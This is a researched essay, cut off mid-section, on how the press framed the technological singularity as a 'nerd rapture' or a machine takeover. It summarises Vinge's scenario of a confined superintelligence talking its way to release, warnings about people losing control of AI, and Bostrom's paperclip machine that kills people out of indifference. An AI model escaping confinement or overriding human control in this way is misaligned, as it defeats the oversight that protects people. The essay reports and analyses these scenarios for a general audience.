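# How Journalists Portrayed the Singularity as a "Nerd Rapture" and a Machine Takeover

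## What the Singularity is, and how it came to be called a rapture

The technological singularity, or Singularity, is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. The statistician I. J. Good published the central argument in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea and set it out at length in a 1993 paper, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularised it. Since 2000, newspapers and magazines have often described the Singularity as a religion for computer enthusiasts, a takeover by machines, or both. Whether those descriptions are fair depends on what Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted, and their predictions differed.

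### The argument and the forecasts

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design machines better than any person can. If people built one, it should be able to improve on their design, because it would be a better designer than they are. The second machine would be a better designer again and could produce a third. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

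This version of the argument doesn't include a speed or a date. It also depends on each round of design bringing a worthwhile gain. If each improvement made the next one much harder to find, progress could level off.

Good was hopeful about the prospect. He held that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

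In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. Another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated that range in notes for a talk at an AI conference, and as of 2026 it has not yet ended.

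Vinge saw four ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. That part of the paper fits badly with any account that puts machines and people on opposite sides.

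He did not think anyone could stop the process. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also doubted that confining the machine would work. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to their release.

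Vinge thought the Singularity could turn out very badly or very well. He suggested that human extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, since the new minds could come to relate to people as people now relate to animals. Minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. At the hopeful end, he described a universe "filled with benevolent gods", a phrase that sounds like prophecy out of context. He was describing what would happen if designers could build binding rules of good conduct into a superhuman machine, so that each owner had a willing servant a thousand times as capable as himself. Vinge called this a wonderful dream but gave a reason to doubt it, which was that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

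The paper also describes how the forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could leave existing hardware short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, nothing would ever wake up, and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age.

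Kurzweil's forecast is more exact and much more optimistic. He projects exponential trends forward. LessWrong, a forum whose members write about AI and reasoning, lists among these trends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. From such trends he expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and he dates the Singularity to 2045. He expects people to merge with the machines, first by adding computing power to their brains and eventually by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer so that the person lives on as software. On this view, someone alive today who stays healthy for long enough might never have to die, and this is the part of the literature that most resembles a promise of salvation.

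### Three schools that disagree

By 2007, the differing accounts of the Singularity had begun to irritate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped found the Singularity Institute, a research charity, in 2000. In a post for the blog of the charity, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted these accounts into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

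Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, which holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few. In its strong form, the school also holds that technological progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. On this view, one can extend Moore's law to 2099 to predict what computers will be able to do that year.

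Vinge stands for the "event horizon", a name that comes from the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Here the core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and the strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky's illustration was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where Deep Blue will move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does. If that holds for minds better than ours at everything, a forecast for 2099 is worthless. (A spectator can still bet on Deep Blue to win, which is a reason to doubt that the future would be *absolutely* unpredictable.)

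Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school, whose core claim is the feedback loop in Good's argument. Its strong claim is about how powerful that loop is. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many further events each event sets off. If each improvement in a machine's intelligence leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one improvement yields about ten in all and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the process keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. On this account, machines would shoot past the curve that leads to 2099, because designers that think at the speed of transistors would replace those that think at the speed of neurons.

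The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extrapolates from a graph contradicts both of the other schools. Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the three together into "Singularity paste". Individual thinkers don't always fit neatly into one school, though. Vinge took his dates from hardware trends and his idea of runaway improvement from Good, then declared the outcome unknowable. He was consistent only because he dated the arrival of superhuman minds and did not try to date what they would do next.

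In 2007, Yudkowsky added a mock fourth school, "Apocalyptism", for people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity. They remembered only that some crazy nerds expected an unspecified huge nerd thing to happen, and that it was "geek religion". He already thought the religious reading reached the public through the press.

### The Rapture and the end of the world

The Rapture is the belief of some Protestants that God will take the faithful up to heaven before or during the last days. They usually base it on a passage in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which living believers rise into the clouds to meet Christ. Many of them expect war and disaster for everyone left on earth. The belief is a familiar part of American life. Mark Williams (1999) mentioned the bumper sticker "In the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless" in *On our way to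 the technorapture*, a review of three books for the technology-business magazine *Red Herring*. He also cited a poll from the 1980s in which 39 percent of Americans agreed that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would come after it.

Apocalyptic beliefs like these hold that the present world will soon end, that something else will replace it, and that some or all people will be rescued. The hope of rescue is messianic if believers expect a saviour to bring it. Stories about uploading and endless life include the rescue but very little destruction, while stories in which machines wipe out humanity include no rescue and so match the Rapture poorly. "Nerd rapture" therefore borrows the rescue from the Christian story and "machine takeover" borrows the destruction, and a writer who uses both labels for one idea may not notice that they describe different outcomes.

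The mood also differs. One of the books under review, Alex Heard's *Apocalypse Pretty Soon*, recounts his travels among Americans who expected the end of the world. Williams reported that Heard found many of them hopeful precisely because they believed things were getting worse. The life-extension enthusiasts bemused him because their hope came from believing things were getting much better.

### Who said "rapture of the nerds" first

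Reporters were poking fun at this circle before the first known use of the phrase. In March 1995 The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on the Extropians, a movement of technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome ageing and the other limits of the body. The story announced a new age of reason and listed "immortality, huge pectoral muscles" among its benefits. It traced the movement's ideas to the pop therapies of the 1970s, the self-help individualism and work-out culture of the 1980s, and libertarian economics.

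Enthusiasts themselves discussed the comparison with religion, so reporters did not have to invent it. In December 1996, one member of the Extropians' mailing list wrote that "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and warned that the concept could lead to cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, answered that his view came from experience of minds better and worse than his own, "and not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He did not regard his position as passive, because he wanted people to create smarter-than-human minds as soon as possible and leave the remaining problems to those minds. He granted that this might look like religious ecstasy to the others.

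The earliest documented use of the phrase is in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character speaks of "the Rapture for nerds", a slightly different wording from the one that caught on. The line is the heroine's jibe at the Outwarders, her people's posthuman rivals. The critic Shalizi used the same four words in the title of his review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, and described the novel as an anarcho-communist space opera.

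MacLeod denies coining the phrase. When Charles Stross discussed the later novel online with Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, he wrote that MacLeod said he had acquired the phrase elsewhere, and that he could not remember the original source. An earlier use may well exist, perhaps in conversation or on a mailing list. In the June 1999 review in *Red Herring*, only a year after MacLeod's novel, Williams reported that the Extropians themselves jokingly spoke of "the technorapture". The word is different, but the report makes an earlier use more plausible.

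The version with "of" appeared as a title in the mid-2000s, when the science-fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Stross published two linked comic novellas together as *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In a note on their joint stories, Doctorow said that he and Stross had "nicked" the phrase from MacLeod. Doctorow explained the comparison in an essay hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, writing that he could not tell whether the Singularity was "a spiritual or a technological belief system", because it offers those who live rightly a moment when the flesh falls away and consciousness rises to an immortal state. In 2008 Richard Dooling, a law professor, published *Rapture for the Geeks*, a non-fiction book about machines that surpass human intelligence. Doctorow and Stross added a third part to their novellas and published the whole as a novel in 2012.

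These writers were less hostile than their title suggests. In the online discussion with Doctorow and colleagues, Stross called himself a sceptic and "not a hater", and thought uploading everyone to an AI heaven would be "kind of cool". Doctorow spoke of measured ambivalence and admitted that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters.

Judging by the documents, the novelist MacLeod used the phrase first, critics and other novelists repeated it, and reporters picked it up from them. The *New York Times* was among the papers that credited MacLeod. By 2010 the comparison had become a stock question. Vinge told his audience that journalists and friends will ask anyone who popularises the Singularity whether it isn't just a religious apocalypse, "a Rapture of the Nerds". He did not dismiss the comparison, but he thought it proved little. One of his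 routes to the Singularity runs through tiny networked sensors and processors in every object, which resembles animism, the belief that spirits inhabit things. He said that many religious analogies are possible because technology now touches the deepest questions about the mind.

### What a frame is

Researchers who study the news call the angle a story takes its *frame*, which includes what the story stresses, whom it blames and what it leaves out. Vinge's paper could support several frames. One reporter could focus on the window from 2005 to 2030 and ask engineers whether the hardware trends will hold. Another could open with the extinction of the human race, and a third with the benevolent gods. All three could quote Vinge correctly, but the first would present the Singularity as a forecast, the second as a threat and the third as a religious belief.

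An article can therefore frame the Singularity as a rapture and still get the idea right. The *Red Herring* review has a rapture in its headline, and Williams discussed the Singularity alongside a cattle breeder in Mississippi who was trying to supply a perfect red heifer for sacrifice in a rebuilt Jewish Temple. He also claimed that for many people the idea maps directly onto an inborn appetite for religion and apocalypse. Yet he summarized Vinge's reasoning accurately, and his main objection, that the future could go many ways and none looked inevitable, was serious and had nothing to do with religion.

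## What newspapers and magazines wrote, 2000 to 2013

On 15 December 2011, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published "Guardians of the Apocalypse", an article about the Singularity Institute. It described the people around the institute as believers in the Singularity, "a sort of nerd rapture" that will come when machines are smarter than people and start to advance technology on their own. In the same sentence, it said the machines would outpace people and, in the worst case, enslave them before "getting bored and grinding us up into fleshy pulp". The article then compared this to what had worried Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

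The sentence begins with roughly what Good described, a machine that takes over the work of advancing technology and leaves people behind. It then adds slavery, boredom and slaughter without giving a reason to expect any of them. The words "in a worst-case scenario" limit the claim, but "nerd rapture" comes before them and applies to the whole sentence. Believers look forward to the Rapture, so a reader could think the institute's supporters were looking forward to the slaughter. The magazine wrote this in its own voice rather than attributing it to a critic.

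The rest of the article was more favorable. Some readers complained about the paragraph, but one who had expected it to lead into an attack on the institute was surprised by how respectful the second half was. An interviewee named Schwall told the magazine that some people with knowledge of the field put humanity's chance of surviving the century at about 50 percent. Even if the true number were one in a billion, he said, "that's too high for me", by which he must have meant the chance of extinction. He was arguing that even a tiny chance of losing everyone is worth some effort to reduce. That argument doesn't depend on what goals machines might have, and it has little in common with a rapture.

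The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, wrote that the magazine also interviewed it about risks to humankind for a companion feature, "The End of the World as We Know It". The magazine announced a doomsday in both titles, though the institute at the centre of the article was trying to prevent one. SFGate, a San Francisco news site, reprinted the article four days later, so the paragraph also reached people who don't read business magazines.

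Other coverage from these years differs from the *Businessweek* paragraph in who is speaking, which of Yudkowsky's three schools the writer has in mind, what goals it attributes to the machines, and whether the writer gives any argument. The *Businessweek* paragraph was unusual in discussing slavery, as much of the prominent coverage was about living for ever.

### Warnings from computer scientists

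In April 2000 *Wired* ran a cover story called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species, as Dixon (2000) told readers of a local newspaper that October in *Manifest Technology*. Joy also challenged technologists to consider the moral side of their work.

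Of those three technologies, only robotics has much to do with intelligent machines. A laboratory could engineer a lethal germ that has no intelligence. Joy's warning therefore fits none of the three schools well. The danger he described comes from how powerful the technologies are and doesn't depend on machines having motives. Dixon's headline, "Star Trek or Terminator?", made this broad warning sound like one about killer robots. It referred to a television series in which technology mostly serves people and a film in which machines try to exterminate them.

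Joy's critics used religious language too. Brown and Duguid began their reply to him with nuclear power in the 1950s. Enthusiasts then expected a small reactor in every home, and with it the end of power monopolies and the death of the city. Pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Each side, they wrote, was waiting for nirvana or Armageddon so that it could tell the other "I told you so". Neither prediction has come true so far. The two forecasts show that people talked about an earlier technology in the same terms long before anyone wrote about a Singularity, though their failure doesn't show that Joy was wrong.

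John Markoff covered the subject twice for the *New York Times* in 2009. His July article, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", ran on a Sunday front page. It reported on a panel of AI researchers who had met that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, at a meeting organised by their professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The article opened with the scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead people to lose control of computer systems, which were doing a growing share of society's work, "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone". Markoff wrote that they feared social disruption and possibly dangerous consequences.

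The article also contained the most prominent comparison with the Rapture up to that point. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who co-chaired the panel, told Markoff that something new had happened in the previous five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, adding that their ideas resonated in some ways with the idea of the Rapture. The scientific meeting Markoff reported on also covered privacy, law and computer security, but the reader who submitted the story to Slashdot singled out Horvitz's remark as "the money quote". The Slashdot thread used the article's headline, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*.

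Horvitz was describing other people's beliefs. The month after Markoff's article, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Its members suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. This account is close to the opposite of Markoff's headline, which said that scientists worried about being outsmarted.

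Markoff's opening is more accurate than his headline, because the panellists did have worries, mostly about the near future. They thought criminals and hostile governments might build malicious software that learns about its victims over long periods and then secretly acts against them. They discussed who would be liable when a partly autonomous system made a harmful medical or military decision. They also wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely each version was.

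The interim report proposes no limit on research, although the panellists may well have debated one. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. They stressed that the two meetings had only a sense of responsibility in common. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, while AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

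Other computer scientists noticed that the story didn't match the meeting. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, said the front-page article read a bit like bad science fiction. The blogger knew several of the panellists. The panel was sceptical on the whole, but one member, David McAllester, told him that machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Bart Selman, the other co-chair, later said in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings about risk had come from outside the field and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

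Horvitz and Selman also suggested why readers conflate salvation with doom. They placed Kurzweil's writings at the utopian end of popular opinion and stories about out-of-control robots at the other. They wrote that both frighten people because they predict radical change and often assume that people will lose control of the machines they make. If they are right, a reporter can alarm readers even by describing Kurzweil's paradise accurately.

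### Kurzweil and the promise of endless life

Kurzweil gave dozens of lectures a year, and reporters went to him more often than to anyone else. Articles about him rarely described machines attacking people. In October 2005, WBUR broadcast *Rise of the Machines*, a radio programme that shared its title with a Terminator film, but in its announcement the station defined the Singularity as the moment when people and their technology become one. WBUR added that Kurzweil welcomed the upheaval, while sceptics looked on "in doubt and dread".

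In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil said that people would become a hybrid of biological and non-biological intelligence. The non-biological part would gradually dominate, and by 2045 the combined intelligence of people and machines would have grown a billionfold. This account has no place for a takeover, because Kurzweil expected people and machines to become one. Someone might still object that a person whose mind is mostly machine has lost something important, but that is different from the fear of enslavement in *Businessweek*.

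Profile writers wrote at length about Kurzweil's health because he wanted to live to see the merger. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Kushner reported that Kurzweil, at 61, was taking 150 pills a day to survive until machines could stop him from ageing. Kushner wrote of an "almost messianic fervor" and quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who called the Singularity "a new religion" and a particularly kooky one. *I, Robot* (2009), a magazine profile from the same period, begins with Kurzweil's dream of becoming a cyborg with billions of microscopic robots in his bloodstream. The profile includes a joke that his flat, robotic way of talking suggested the change had already begun, and it describes fans who "worship him as a kind of prophet". He was giving 70 speeches a year at $30,000 each.

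When these writers turned to religion, they had in mind the promise of escaping death. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, part of the engineering magazine's special report on the Singularity, traced the nickname "rapture of the geeks" to this wish. If people can upload their minds and move from one mechanical body or virtual paradise to another, they need never face death, illness, bad food "or poor cellphone reception". The New York Review of Books was more sober. Its reviewer summarised Kurzweil as arguing that knowledge is about to grow so suddenly that immortality becomes technically feasible, and noted that one of his later books is mostly advice on diet, exercise and preventive medicine.

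In June 2010 the Sunday business section of the *New York Times* ran a long article by Ashlee Vance, "In the Singularity Movement, Humans Are So Yesterday", whose title suggests a machine takeover. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?*, published the same day, introduced Vance's article with a definition of the Singularity that includes no hostile machines. In this definition, technology will inevitably collide with biology and give people "mastery over our mortality". People would cure diseases, stop ageing and create artificial experiences indistinguishable from natural ones. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan called Vance's article a puff piece, meaning that it was too flattering to its subject.

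The best-informed of these writers looked beyond Kurzweil. Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, noted that the Singularity did not originate with him. It discussed Vinge's 1993 lecture, whose tone it described as "half-troubled, half-exuberant", and then Yudkowsky and the founding of the Singularity Institute. This history matters for the question of machine takeover because Vinge raised the possibility of extinction, which readers would miss if they knew only Kurzweil, the most cheerful of the main thinkers.

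### Immortality and annihilation in *Time*

Lev Grossman's cover story for Time (2011) probably did more than any other article to bring the Singularity to a general audience. The cover line was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and on the contents page Time announced that humans and machines were about to merge. Time ran the same cover in every edition worldwide. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called it the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity in the popular media so far. Only fourteen months earlier, the men's magazine *GQ* had used the words "Now Things Get Really Freaky" to advertise its own story on the subject.

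Early in the story, Grossman lists what might happen once machines are smarter than people. People might merge with them and become super-intelligent cyborgs. The machines might treat the effects of old age and prolong life indefinitely, or people might scan their minds into computers and live there as software. These three possibilities would benefit people. The fourth gets one short sentence, "Maybe the computers will turn on humanity and annihilate us." Grossman writes that all four would transform the species beyond recognition.

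The article as a whole has a similar balance, with several paragraphs on life extension and one, later on, about the danger from machines. It describes an experiment in which Harvard researchers reversed the damage in prematurely aged mice by giving them an enzyme. Aubrey de Grey, a British biologist, explains why he thinks doctors could repair an ageing body much as mechanics maintain a vintage car. Kurzweil, then 62, takes up to 200 pills and supplements a day and hopes to bring his dead father back to life. In the paragraph on danger, he admits that nobody knows what an advanced artificial intelligence would choose to do.

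Grossman gave more of the argument than most reporters. He explained that Kurzweil had plotted the computing power that $1,000 could buy and found that it doubled every couple of years. The curve stayed steady when Kurzweil extended it back to 1900, through the relays and vacuum tubes that preceded the transistor. Grossman then described the feedback loop, quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and said that nobody could predict such a machine's behaviour, so his article covered all three schools. He mentioned that many singularitarians (people who expect the Singularity and think it should shape what they do now) disagree with Kurzweil, but he didn't say that forecasting 2045 from a graph is hard to reconcile with calling the outcome unknowable.

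In *Time*, Grossman quoted Good's statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, but left out Good's condition that the machine must be docile. Without that condition, the statement reads as simply good news and omits the problem of making the machine docile. Grossman did return to the problem when he said that the Singularity Institute wanted to make sure that AI would be friendly. He added that bringing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere is "a basic Darwinian error", so his worry was competition for resources.

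Grossman attributed the religious comparison to others. He reported that many people considered the Singularity nonsense, "a Silicon Valley version of the Evangelical story of the Rapture", but said that most serious critics asked instead whether a computer could truly become intelligent. One of them, the biologist Dennis Bray, argued that the components of living cells can take up a huge number of different states and so store far more information than electronic circuits do. Grossman never called the movement a religion himself, but when he described Kurzweil's future in his own words, he wrote that "Death loses its sting once and for all", which echoes Paul's first letter to the Corinthians.

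He also told readers that the Singularity was a serious hypothesis, no more science fiction than a weather forecast. The comparison was generous, because weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and have done so many thousands of times, while nobody had yet been able to check a forecast of the Singularity. In *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, a writer for the libertarian magazine *Reason* found the article "pretty respectful" of its subjects.

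*The Week*'s short summary, *TIME's report on our robotic future*, ran to a few hundred words. It picked out the article's five most extreme predictions and told readers that humans might be obsolete by 2045, overtaken by artificial intelligence, as *Time* had "ominously" said. The cover of *Time* had promised immortality for the same year. Grossman did mention annihilation, so *The Week* had some basis for its account, but it emphasized replacement where he had emphasized survival.

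### Glenn Beck explains the intelligence explosion

Glenn Beck, a conservative American broadcaster, admired the idea of the Singularity, though he might seem the likeliest person to present it as a false religion. He interviewed Kurzweil on CNN Headline News in May 2008, after trying for ten years to get him as a guest, and ended his 2012 book *Cowards* with a chapter called "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion". The text of the chapter appears in *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, a post on a forum where several of the cited researchers were well known.

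The chapter gives one of the clearest popular statements of the argument from this period. It calls Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity rather vague and sets it apart from an "older, more precise notion", the intelligence explosion. It then restates Good's feedback loop in everyday language. The result could be as superior to people at science and politics as a calculator is at arithmetic. Among the chapter's sources are papers by Yudkowsky and by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. (One member of the forum pointed out that Beck openly says he uses ghostwriters, so the clarity may not be his own.)

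A sidebar in the chapter is about the aims that machines far smarter than people would have. According to the sidebar, people could no more negotiate with such machines than chimpanzees can negotiate with people, so it would matter a great deal if the machines' aims differed from human ones. Every kind of AI that people then knew how to build would have different aims, and designers would need new methods for making sense of human preferences before they could build one that shared human aims. The claim is frightening, but it comes with a reason and a proposal for research, whereas the reason *Businessweek* had given six months earlier was boredom.

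The main text is far more cheerful than the sidebar and doesn't fit well with it. It promises cures for cancer, clean energy, backup copies of one's mind and perhaps an end to death. It also says that "The machines won't be the problem; humans will be," meaning politicians, regulators and established companies, who try to slow progress because it threatens their power. The chapter does warn of a kind of bondage, which it calls "serfdom", but it blames those who want the public to depend on government.

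Beck's television network continued to mix hope and alarm. In November 2012, a month before a supposed Mayan date for the end of the world, TheBlaze's *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012) joked that Kurzweil put "the end of the world as we know it" in the 2040s. He expected it to be followed by a new type of humanity that would not necessarily die. On this point, the network quoted Grossman's passage in *Time* on functional immortality but left out his sentence on annihilation. Beck himself was more wary of the companies involved. Danaylov (2012), in *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil*, quoted him as telling Kurzweil that he tried not to use Google.

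A year later, *What happens when machine overtakes man* (Weingarten, 2013) reported Beck's view that there was "nothing to fear as long as we are in control". Beck thought no government could stop the trend and that regulation was the wrong answer. He wanted people to be strong in "ethics, and community and decency". This view places the danger in the character of the people who use the machines. It leaves out a possibility raised by the sidebar in Beck's own book, that even decent people might build a machine with the wrong aims.

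### The articles compared

| Article | Who is speaking | School | What the machines want | Argument given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy in *Wired*, 2000, as told by Dixon | Joy | None of the three | Nothing | Three technologies are powerful enough to endanger the species |
| *Rise of the Machines*, WBUR, 2005 | Kurzweil | Accelerating change | Nothing; they merge with people | The pace of evolution is about to explode |
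| Markoff in the *New York Times*, July 2009 | AI researchers, including Horvitz | Intelligence explosion, which the panel doubted | Nothing; people lose control of them | Further advances could disrupt society |
| Vance in the *New York Times*, 2010, as introduced by Silicon Valley Watcher | Kurzweil's movement | Accelerating change | Nothing; people use them to master death | Technology and biology will inevitably collide |
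| Grossman in Time, 2011 | Kurzweil, de Grey and some critics | All three | Nobody can know | Computing trends and Good's feedback loop |
| "Guardians of the Apocalypse", *Businessweek*, 2011 | The magazine itself, in the paragraph on the Singularity | Intelligence explosion | To enslave people, until they get bored | None for slavery or killing |
| "Adapt or Die", in Beck's *Cowards*, 2012 | Beck, citing the Singularity Institute | Intelligence explosion, with Kurzweil's trends | Something other than what people want | An AI that designs better AI |
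| Interview article, TheBlaze, 2012 | Kurzweil | Accelerating change | Nothing; they merge with people | Technology advances exponentially |

These are prominent articles, not a random sample, so the table can't show how common each kind of story was. It does show that the school a writer followed largely determined the rest of the story. Writers who followed Kurzweil didn't need to give machines a motive, because in his account the machines become part of us. What a machine would want matters only if it stays separate from people and improves itself. *Businessweek* and Beck's chapter both started from that assumption but gave very different answers.

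The machine takeover appeared more often in headlines than in the articles themselves. "Rise of the Machines" introduced a conversation about merging with computers, and "Humans Are So Yesterday" ran above a story that a commentator took, the same day, to be about conquering death. In October 2012 the technology site The Verge put the rapture of the nerds, becoming gods and the end of the human race in a single headline. Editors usually write the headlines, and the reporter may have no say in them. The articles more often discussed Kurzweil's vitamin pills, but someone who only glanced at the headlines could easily have concluded that machines were coming to replace humanity.

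## How coverage changed once scientists and AI companies gave the warning, 2014 to 2026

In May 2014, four scientists warned readers of a British newspaper about superhuman machines. They were Stephen Hawking, probably the most famous physicist alive; Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physics professors at MIT; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written a textbook on AI. Unlike Kurzweil, none of them was known for promising endless life. Over the next twelve years, heads of the companies building the machines began to give the warning too. Reporters began to explain the argument more often and more accurately, but many kept the religious vocabulary.

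The headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* began with the name of its most famous author, and the text opened with *Transcendence*, a film starring Johnny Depp that was then in cinemas. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so could be "our worst mistake in history".

The four scientists added to Good's argument the point that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than it does in a human brain. A machine that surpassed the brain could repeatedly improve its own design, and they noted that Vinge had called the result a "singularity". They imagined such a machine outsmarting financial markets and developing weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone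 can.

The article does not explain what the machine would want, so it shows why a superhuman machine might be hard to stop, but not why anyone would need to stop it. It compares the situation to a message from an alien civilisation that expects to arrive in a few decades, to which humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. The comparison makes the lack of preparation vivid, but readers have to imagine the aliens' intentions, and most will have done so from films.

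The technology site TechRadar put the takeover in its headline, *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, as with "Rise of the Machines" in 2005. The writer suggested that *Transcendence* had got Hawking thinking. The scientists had opened their warning with a film, which made this kind of coverage easy. But they had mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only as an early symptom of a race between technology companies, and they expected later achievements to dwarf it.

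### Doomsday as a research subject

Two magazine profiles from the same year introduced readers to researchers who studied human extinction. The New Republic ran *Apocalypse Soon*, which first appeared in the *New Statesman*, under a headline about meeting the scientists preparing for "the End Times". The reporter visited the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and called its staff "students of the apocalypse", but made a distinction that the headline had blurred. Earlier doomsayers had relied on religion or superstition, the reporter wrote, while these researchers wanted to work out how likely each disaster was and whether anyone could prevent it.

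The profile also gave a reason why machines might harm people, which was missing from the *Independent* article. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded the institute, pointed out that gorillas do badly even though few people set out to harm them, because humans are cleverer and arrange the world around their own needs. He also described a superintelligent machine whose only task is to make paper clips, and which works out that it could make more of them with the carbon in human bodies. Daniel Dewey, who had left Google to join the institute, explained that a programmer couldn't easily rule this out because nobody knew how to tell a machine to achieve a simple goal and do nothing else that has a drastic effect on the world.

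In both examples, people die because the machine is indifferent to them, rather than bored or cruel, as it was in *Businessweek*'s paragraph three years earlier.

Bostrom told the reporter that the enthusiasts he had met on mailing lists in the 1990s were "mainly crackpots", and that serious researchers stayed away because they feared colleagues would think they were crackpots too. This helps to explain why reporters kept describing the singularity in religious terms, since those who looked for experts before 2014 had found few professors and many enthusiasts.

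A profile in Salon that summer ranked the dangers and put an engineered virus first, because the technology to make one already existed. It called "mutiny by the machines" probably the least likely in the short term and "by far the coolest". In the writer's own account of the argument, a machine as far above people as people are above beetles would reshape the world to suit its goals, and people would be at its mercy. The word "mutiny" doesn't fit that account, because it suggests a crew that resents its captain. The writer also quoted a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about hidden factories that release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. The article introduced this passage, which sounds like pure science fiction out of context, as something a machine might do if it decided that people were in its way.

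The *Salon* writer wondered why people who feared extinction were so cheerful, and why they cared so much about the least likely disaster. The writer's answer was that this disaster had "a utopian flip side". Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), said that getting AI right might be the best thing that ever happened in the universe, and spoke of human consciousness surviving for thousands of years. This is close to the rapture comparison, but doesn't use the word. It may correctly explain what attracted some people to the subject, but the article contains two other explanations. The astronomer Martin Rees said that anyone who sees how much good could lie ahead will worry more about losing it. The field was also tiny. All the institutes together spent about $4 million a year, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who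 funded several of them, complained that people spent more on lipstick.

### The *New Yorker* and Nick Bostrom

By late 2015, *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had recommended it. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, gave his argument more space than any earlier magazine piece discussed here, and gave his critics nearly as much.

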